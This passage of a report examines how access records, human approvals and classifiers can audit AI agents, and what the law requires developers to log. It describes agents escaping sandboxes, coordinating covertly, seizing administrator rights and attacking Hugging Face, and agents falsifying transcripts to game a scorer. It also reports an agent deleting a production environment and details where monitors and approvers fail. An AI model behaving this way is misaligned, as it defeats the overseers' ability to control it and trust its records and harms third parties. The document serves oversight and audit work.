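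These experiments mostly used questions and puzzles, not requests for access. A company could run a closer test on its own agents in an isolated copy of the store. It would give an agent the same repair task many times and, in half the runs, add a colleague's note asking for wider access. If the agent requests more access in the runs with the note, it should mention the note in its stated reasons. The share of those requests that mention the note would directly measure how far the company can rely on the agent's stated reasons.

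### A confirmation is not a grant

If an agent's stated reason is weak evidence, more depends on the person who approves the request. Reyes approved request 5531 in the access-request service, which the agent does not control. Many agents also ask for confirmation in their own chat window, where the harness both displays the question and records the click.

Two emails in Zhao's worked case show the difference between an approval logged by a firm's authorisation server and one found only in the agent's log. At 10:02:11 on 4 March 2026, the server logs a user's approval of a grant for one recipient and one attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logs the delivery of the agent's matching email, tx-19. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to press@example.net in another email, tx-23. The agent's log contains a confirmation under the same user's name, but the server has no grant for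 this email.

The confirmation for tx-23 proves only that the interface logged a click under the user's account. The user may have clicked, or the software may have recorded a click that never happened. The verdict is based on the missing grant, as it was for the write of 17 June.

Zhao generalises this in an *authorisation corollary* of the "same records" lemma, which applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action and the values that determine its effect. If the independent records lack this approval for even one action, no sound rule can return SUPPORTED. The proof follows the one for unrecorded writes. Even if a person did approve the action, the independent records and the agent's log could be the same in a history where nobody did.

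A company can avoid this outcome by sending the confirmation through the authorisation server. Section 10.7 of the July 2026 draft on agent authentication from the IETF (2026) requires this for confirmations given during a task. The agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient, and the click must correspond to a grant that the server issued. The draft suggests using OpenID's Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol that lets the server send a notification to the person's phone. The person approves or refuses on the phone, and the agent never handles their credentials.

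If the research team had used such a system on 17 June, the server would have logged either a grant from Reyes or a refusal, and the click in the harness's log would not be the only record.

CIBA's message flow does not suit an agent that discovers partway through a task that it needs permission, as research-agent-07 did before making request 5531. Lombardo, who helped write the draft, identifies approval in the middle of a task as an open gap.

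### Approving the exact action

The authorisation corollary also applies when a server logs an approval but omits an important *argument* (a value supplied to the action). For example, a logged grant to "send email" does not show whether the person approved the particular recipient or attachment.

The policy in Zhao's example requires the grant to name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The gateway computes its own hash of the file it delivers. If the agent changes even one character after the approval, the hashes don't match, and the auditor can see that the person approved a different document. Zhao recommends that the gateway check the grant before delivery, which would stop a violating email instead of leaving it for an auditor to find.

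A narrower grant than the one Reyes approved could name the index files listed in TRAIN-418, but it could not include the hashes of the repaired files, because the hashes aren't known until the agent rebuilds the files. The agent could write its repairs to a temporary folder and then request a second approval to copy files with those exact hashes into the live store. This would leave very good evidence of what Reyes approved, but it would mean interrupting Reyes a second time.

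Even an exact grant does not prove that the approver understood it. An approver who sees only a file's hash cannot tell what the file contains. The approval screen therefore needs to show a readable summary of the change, which a component other than the agent should generate.

### What approvers notice

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user before it runs most commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

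Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. This suggests they read some requests, although a person may reject a plan for reasons of taste rather than safety.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals yield the full comparison:

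| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than using the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

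These rates allow a rough estimate of how much an approval entry shows about a request's safety. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, and reviewers approve 97% of the safe requests and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones, then 0.89% of approved requests are dangerous, only about a tenth less than the original 1%. With the classifier's detection rate and the 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions that Anthropic measured earlier, the share would be about 0.11%.

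Anthropic sells the product and benefits from a result that favours the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval could not hurt them, and an engineer responsible for a training store may well be more careful. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

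A company can test its approvers with planted requests, much as an auditor can test access reviewers with planted entries. The auditor could then use the share of planted requests the approvers caught to decide how much weight to give the approvals in the log.

### A thousand hours a day

Careful review of every request quickly becomes impractical. Anthropic's count for one internal platform in September 2026 was 30,000 agents. Assume that each agent makes one access request a day, and that a reviewer needs two minutes to read the request, open the ticket and decide. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen to be modest:

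30,000 requests × 2 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours a day

This would take 125 people working eight hours a day without breaks, each deciding 240 requests. In the experiment, the detection rate had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts. Limiting each reviewer to 50 requests a day would take 600 people, each working less than two hours a day. Agents that work all day could easily make ten requests each, which would require ten times as many reviewers.

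The total falls to about 83 hours if reviewers spend ten seconds on each request. Nobody can open a ticket and judge whether it warrants the access in ten seconds, so the log would fill with approvals that are poor evidence that the access was warranted.

People respond to frequent approval prompts by removing them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules in effect allow any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The equivalent in an access system would be a standing privilege that somebody granted to stop the requests.

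*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends saving people's attention for consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, highly uncertain cases, and actions that affect someone other than the person who delegated the task. Its survey of 63 papers and other public documents on agents suggests that developers seldom explain where they place these human checkpoints. Of the documents, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were. The other systems may still have good checkpoints, since the survey covered only public material.

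### What the alternatives leave in the log

A company can reduce the load in several ways, which leave different evidence for an auditor:

| Method | What the log can contain | Who judged the individual request |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves a batch | A grant with a list of permitted actions | A person, as part of the list |
| The system takes the reason from the task record | A ticket or instruction with its own author and date | Whoever or whatever approves the request |
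| A rule decides | The rule's version, the facts it used and the result | Nobody; a person wrote the rule beforehand |
| A second model decides | The model's version, the text it received and its verdict | A model |

In Zhao's example, one grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person approves them as a batch. Zhao prefers this to confirming each action because confirming each action may encourage people to trust the system too readily. An auditor can still match every email to the list. If each batch replaced 20 requests, the 30,000 daily requests would become 1,500 decisions, which would take reviewers 250 hours a day at ten minutes each. The benefit depends on the grant's scope. An auditor can check a grant for the 20 files in TRAIN-418, but one for "index maintenance this month" is close to a standing privilege.

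The access-request service can fetch the text of ticket TRAIN-418 from the ticketing system and store it with the request, so the approver reads what the data team wrote instead of the agent's paraphrase. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual's IETF draft, similarly lets the agent send the authorisation server a hash or identifier of the user's original prompt. The server can use this reference to show the user the prompt during approval, and can include the reference in the token for auditors.

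Citing a hash of the prompt links the privilege to something a person actually asked for. However, the hash is only useful if somebody has kept the prompt. The agent also chooses which prompt to cite in this design, so the server should check that the prompt belongs to the task. If an agent makes a request on its own initiative, there may be no instruction to cite, and the log should clearly record that.

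Software could apply a rule that approves any request citing an open ticket written by a person, naming only files listed in that ticket, and lasting at most three hours. The agent's written explanation would play no part in the decision. An auditor can run the same version of the rule on the same facts and should get the same answer, which is not possible with a person's judgement. The IETF draft lets each company choose the format of such policies, but it requires them to be versioned and reviewable and advises auditing agents' recorded behaviour against them.

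The evidence is then more about the rule than the request, and a mistake in the rule affects every request it covers. A rule that will decide thousands of requests is worth hours of review, so reviewing rules is probably the best use of reviewers' time for routine access.

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a second model, the classifier from the experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. Among auto mode's successes inside the company, Anthropic reports a case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the action because the role did not match the request.

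The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not mislead the classifier. Anthropic reports that when its engineers restored both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Because the engineers restored both together, the result doesn't show how much harm the explanations did alone.

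METR's monitors, by contrast, performed better when they could read an agent's reasoning. The two results are compatible because a monitor searches the reasoning for signs of trouble, while an approver may treat an explanation as a reason to approve the request. An access system could apply both findings by deciding requests without the agent's justification and keeping the justification for later investigation.

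The version of the classifier that Anthropic first described missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, 30,000 safe requests a day would produce 120 mistaken refusals, which people could review in four hours. Both rates come from coding commands, so a company would have to measure them again for access requests.

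In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An exact list of permitted actions would settle such cases, because the classifier would only have to check whether the action was on it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

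For an auditor, the classifier's verdict is evidence that a particular model did not flag the particular text it was given. The log should name the classifier and its version in the approver field. If the system enters Reyes's name there because Reyes switched the classifier on, the log will record a human decision that nobody made. Policy S-4 requires approval by a signed-in engineer, so a write approved only by the classifier would contradict the June claim, however good the classifier was.

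## What did the records show in real incidents?

Investigators of a real incident have to use whatever records survive, and they often get them from the company under investigation. The best-documented case involving agents is from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a smaller case at Amazon, the company and a newspaper disagree about the cause, and outsiders have no records to check.

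### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. All the agents could fetch software packages from an internal service, Artifactory. Agents used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet, where they found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 10 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems.

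Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time as theirs. Four kinds of record bear on the case:

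| Record | Who wrote or supplied it | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face, partly from logs that the agents left on an outside sandbox | What the intruder reached and which credentials it touched | Which model was acting, and who ran it |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | Unusual activity in the research environment | How serious it was, and later its link to Hugging Face |
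| About 1.2 million message-board entries | Agents wrote them; OpenAI supplied a copy | What the agents told one another | Whether agents had deleted or edited any entries |
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI | Which models took part, and their stated reasoning | Missing activity and some false entries |

### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. The company had used its action log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

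The log served its purpose. A company under attack sees the credentials an intruder presents. Here, they belonged to Hugging Face's own users and services, and nothing in such credentials identifies a model.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox and matched them with the company's own platform logs, according to the company's later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The match makes the recovered actions more credible because Hugging Face's platform had recorded their effects independently. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions the investigators could recover.

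OpenAI's investigation began separately on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles associated with Artifactory. According to OpenAI, nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

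These matches identified the attacker. Hugging Face had recorded what somebody did with the credentials, and OpenAI had recorded which of its systems had held them. If either company had logged only that "a valid credential" was in use, and not which one, the two investigations might have stayed separate for longer.

### Warnings that people read

OpenAI's records showed signs of trouble well before the attack. According to OpenAI, around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

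Heavy traffic from the agents then made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know how significant the message board was.

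People had seen the evidence and judged it less serious than it was, so better logging alone would not have fixed this. A company should record its response to an alert as carefully as it records a grant of access. The entry for 27 June would ideally include who decided to let the run continue, what they knew about the message board, and why they considered it safe. An investigator could then tell whether the responders lacked information or misjudged it.

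OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the people who tested the system did so after the breach and knew what to look for. Even if the claim is right, the responders on duty would still have had to decide that this alert, unlike the one in June, was a reason to stop.

### What access records could show

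OpenAI's timeline gives the time of many events to the minute, and some entries include a service's response code, so at least some records of use evidently existed. Wijk and colleagues could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they worked mainly from the transcripts and the message board. The access records could have answered different questions, though several features of the setup limited what they could show.

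Many of the research workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design, so the credential alone can't show which agent wrote a message. OpenAI removed the shared credential from the workloads when it rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 9 July Artifactory then issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Requests made with those tokens would be at least as hard to attribute.

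Comparing grants with live settings would not have revealed the message board either. Wijk and colleagues say that agents could post to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. The agents had the privileges OpenAI meant to grant, but used them for a purpose nobody had anticipated. An auditor could have noticed this only in the use records, where a package service was suddenly receiving thousands of entries unrelated to packages.

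The administrator accounts make a better case for access records. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator rights and created two accounts with those rights, at 20:28 and 20:37. Responders opened a security incident almost nine days later. A daily check of the live system's administrators against the grants that people had approved should have exposed both accounts by the next day. The check would need a list of approved grants stored outside Artifactory, beyond the reach of its administrators. In July the agents created administrator accounts again, and on 20 July responders removed 22 that models had created.

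A comparison of accounts would miss privileges that the agents held without an account. By 13 July they had obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with that key can make a valid token outside the service, so a log of issued tokens would not include it. To detect the forgery, an auditor would have to check every token the service accepted against those it had issued.

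On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material that earlier agents had taken and left behind, made a new token and regained administrator access. One AI system had in effect passed a privilege to another, and no request, approval or grant recorded the transfer. An auditor who relied on grants would have concluded that neither model had ever been an administrator.

On 10 July, some agents made ordinary requests for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues report that a few succeeded. OpenAI has not observed any agent create a Hugging Face account, so these requests presumably came from the accounts of people whose credentials the agents had found. The approvals would be genuine, but whoever gave them had no way to know that the requester was an agent.

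### How complete were the transcripts?

The agents' transcripts could fill many of these gaps if investigators had the right ones. OpenAI searched for transcripts with signs of the intrusion and gave Wijk and colleagues about 80, then about 200 more. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The result suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI ran a larger test and estimated the share at about 30%.

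OpenAI had at first preferred to proceed with the data it had already shared, because collecting everything would take substantial extra time. After this completeness test, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A simple search had selected every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's location during the incident. An outsider can judge a rule like this much more easily than someone's choice of which transcripts are "relevant".

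The investigators repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300:

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the share captured in the transcripts could be from about 86% to 97%. The estimate of the agents' share is also slightly generous, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

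Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Sandbox resets erased the record of the agent's recent work, and the investigators estimate that 3–4% of activity was lost as a result. An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early. By Zhao's standard, transcripts with these gaps could not support a claim that covers every action.

The test also could not detect activity that left no trace on the board. Agents sometimes exchanged files through other services, although scans of the transcripts suggested this was a small minority of their communication. For the period before 6 July, the investigators saw one transcript and no board messages. OpenAI attested that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from those days. It also says it preserved the old Artifactory service's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

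The board could have been altered before it was copied. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found several attempts to delete or edit messages, none of them successful, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They consider serious alteration unlikely but can't rule it out. A checkpoint of the board from 13 July, held by someone outside OpenAI, would have let them check whether anything had changed since.

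### Reconstructed times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover all of those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where a transcript showed the time, for example in the output of a command, and estimated when the actions in between took place.

Suppose an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and again at 10:10, twenty steps later. The method spreads the steps evenly over the ten minutes, so it puts the fifth step at 10:02:30. If the agent spent eight of those minutes on the first step, the estimate is almost six minutes too early.

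To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and measured the error. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without known times. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for a sample of 20 actions. Ten of the investigators' times for these actions were clock readings, accurate to within seconds, and the other ten were estimates, accurate to within a few minutes.

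The two published reports mostly agree on timing. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. They disagree on the number of credentials, with Wijk and colleagues describing two and OpenAI listing 14. An access log from Hugging Face could show how many of the 14 the agents used.

Errors of a few minutes make little difference to the timeline of a five-day attack, but they would matter for a claim like the one about June. Reyes approved request 5531 only four minutes before the agent's first write, so with reconstructed times an auditor might be unable to prove that the approval came first.

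### False entries and OpenAI's word

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently to mislead an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues' search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. They describe the cases they found as small tests that were obvious to a reader. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could have missed records that agents had altered well enough to look honest.

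The investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The finding and the statement could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. OpenAI should clarify whether they do, because it plans to rely more heavily on such monitoring.

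The investigators relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no signs of redaction, though careful redaction would leave none. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

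None of this is evidence that OpenAI hid anything. It supplied more data each time the investigators found a gap, including data that made the incident look worse. But nearly all the records came from the company whose agents had carried out the attack. The main exception is Hugging Face's log. An investigator could compare the 17,600 actions it recorded with the transcripts to look for gaps, regardless of what OpenAI had attested.

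### What it cost to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They spent an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million.

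GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It ran only about 5% of the agents, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in some of its analysis. They did catch ordinary errors. It once overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

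Hugging Face also used a model to analyse its log. The hosted commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The task was smaller, and 17,000 separate events are much easier to sort and check than long transcripts. Access records contain less information than transcripts but are also easier to sort and check, because software can match them by account, time and resource without a model's interpretation.

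### Three accounts of the motive

The published accounts disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, believes they were trying to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they believed to be impossible.

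OpenAI's figures support part of this last explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that thought their task had no solution had little reason to look for one. But an agent might have hoped to find either a solution or a clue about the scorer in the same private dataset.

As with request 5531, access records can't show which of these motives the agents had. The agents' written reasoning is more useful, and many agents stated their aims openly. But the investigators relied on a model to select and summarise much of it, and they warn that the result may be too charitable to the agents. The motive makes no difference to a company deciding which credentials to replace, but it matters more to OpenAI, which has to decide what to change in training.

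### Amazon, Kiro and the role that allowed too much

In December 2025 an AWS service called Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, failed in one region for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported the cause the following February. According to Reuters, the newspaper said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

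That same week, Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and The Stack quotes Amazon as calling this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". GeekWire quotes Amazon's argument that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

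Both explanations can be true. The role made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper is right, Kiro chose to do it. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon argues, but might have recognised that this was a bad way to fix the problem. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage in either case.

Outsiders can't go much further, because they have two accounts and no records. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that AWS never made its internal report on the cause public, and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Amazon could settle most of the disagreement with records that a company of its kind would normally keep:

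| Open question | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Was the role broader than the company had approved? | The role's definition on that day, and the approval for any change to it |
| Did the engineer or Kiro choose the deletion? | The engineer's instructions and Kiro's session log |
| Did anyone confirm the deletion first? | The approval record, or the permission prompt and its answer |
| Was there a second outage involving an AI tool? | Amazon's internal incident reviews for those months |

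The role's history matters because Amazon's description of a misconfigured role could fairly cover two different faults. If somebody had widened the role without approval, its settings no longer matched what the company had granted. If the role was exactly as approved, the access system worked correctly, and the mistake was in the approval or in what the engineer expected the role to allow.

The access log alone can't settle the second question if Kiro worked under the engineer's login, as Okafor's coding agent does. Amazon could then truthfully say that its records show a user deleting the environment. Only Kiro's own log, or a separate identity for Kiro, would show who made the choice.

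A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that there had been two outages related to AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". That denial would not necessarily cover an event elsewhere in the company.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person's approval should appear in the log before a similar change. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the engineer who runs an agent is allowed to review its request, no second person has to approve it.

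## What must AI developers record, and who may inspect it?

Investigators saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI agreed to show them, and Amazon has kept its report on the outage private. Newer AI laws require some developers to keep logs, report on internal use or hire auditors. Most of these duties concern the events a system produces or the risks a model poses. They would rarely require a company to keep a record of an access request such as request 5531, including who approved it and why, or to let an outsider read that record.

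### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its logging duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as machinery (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement (Annex III). Article 12 requires these systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the recorded events to help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and allow monitoring of its operation.

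Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Kainan and Hershman explain that Article 26(6) gives the deployer, the organisation using the system, the same duty for the logs it controls.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

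If research-agent-07 were a high-risk system and the duties already applied, its logs should cover the write of 17 June, which is plainly relevant to monitoring its operation. But a log could satisfy Article 12 without containing any grant or justification, because the article concerns events that the system can record automatically. The harness's log might be enough to comply, and Article 12's general rule does not require a separately written log to check it against.

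An agent that repairs index files is probably not high-risk. Kainan and Hershman point out that the rules do not govern a development tool just because a company used it to make another product. They also note that the Act does not define a format for an agent's session log.

Technical standards could supply that detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both can still change, so neither is a safe basis for deciding which fields to keep. The European Union's amendment, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late preparation of standards in its recitals as one reason for the postponement.

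A voluntary standard comes closer to an access record. Kainan and Hershman quote a requirement from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that audit logs record an AI system's "security-critical proactive actions". Each entry must include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision's outcome. With those fields, an auditor could check whether Reyes approved a write to a particular file. The required fields do not include a stated reason.

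### Reports and audits of internal use

Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show how they meet the Act's duties for such models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Measure 7.1, which requires signatories to describe how a model has been used, including its use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level description of how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. A developer could comply by writing that agents maintain its training infrastructure, without naming the accounts, the privileges or the people who approved them.

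California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper observe that the state receives confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and that the law has no mechanism for independent verification. The law also protects covered employees who report problems, so an engineer who found that an agent had unapproved administrator rights might be protected when reporting a serious danger.

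A quarterly summary can also be out of date when it arrives. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 does not define which changes to a system require an updated disclosure between reports. If the research team gave research-agent-07 its bulk-restore tool two weeks after a summary, the state might not hear about it for ten weeks, and the next summary might also omit it.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ...", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework. If the framework promises that an engineer approves every agent's write access, the auditor has a specific commitment to check and a reason to ask for the grant log. A promise to apply "appropriate access controls" would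 leave the auditor with the same problem as the claim that agents "only have the access they need".

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Grants and approvals | Reasons for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Not required as such | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Reports on how a model is used, including to develop other models | Not required | General uses only |
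| California's SB 53 | Risk management for internal use, with regular summaries to the state | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A published framework and a yearly independent audit | Only if needed to check compliance | Only if needed to check compliance |
| OWASP requirement 12.4.2 (voluntary) | Audit logs of security-critical proactive actions | Approver, time, parameters and outcome | Not mentioned |

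### Does the law cover systems used only inside a company?

California's law refers expressly to internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that it does not define important terms such as "extensively", which help determine when duties apply. They find the same gap in New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but its enforcement provisions would apply only when a developer releases a system externally.

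The EU AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo bases the case for coverage on the Act's definitions. The Act applies to providers "putting into service" AI systems in the Union, and it defines that phrase to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use". Its definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users. A developer that lets staff in a European office use an internal agent could therefore be putting that agent into service.

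Pistillo also considers whether "placing on the market" requires a sale. The Act defines the phrase in terms of supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and under other EU product rules, commercial activity is broad enough to include a company's use of goods in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines offer some support for this broad reading, since their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include use for internal processes.

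However, Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that an agent on a training cluster does only research and is therefore excluded.

Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act as exempting testing before internal deployment but covering use afterwards, unless the system meets the "sole purpose" condition. Kwon and Casper also consider that exception narrow. On this reading, an agent built on a model that the company also sells would be unlikely to qualify, because the company did not develop the model only for research. An experimental model built only to study training methods would be more likely to qualify.

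This is a reasonable interpretation, but no court has to accept it, and Pistillo describes the question as open. It is also unclear how courts will read "in the Union" when the agent, the servers and most of the staff are in California. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment did not rewrite the central phrase, and Article 2(1)(a) still refers to placing on the market and putting into service.

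Even if the Act covers an internal agent, it may not require logging, because Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems. For a research agent, the developer's duties for its general-purpose model may matter more, but under the code of practice developers meet those duties by reporting on the model rather than recording its privileges.

### Internal auditors

A developer's own auditors can read access records before any of these questions are settled. The EU code of practice gives developers a reason to employ internal auditors. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as a way to meet that commitment.

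Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of governance from audits of the systems around a model. A governance audit relies mostly on interviews and documents, so it is cheap, but the documents can look sound while the controls fail. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach, and still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read policy S-4 and interviewed the identity team might approve of both and still miss the write of 17 June. A systems audit would test whether the store's logging and access controls worked in practice. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT auditors already have most of the necessary skills.

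Staffing affects both what auditors can see and whether outsiders believe them:

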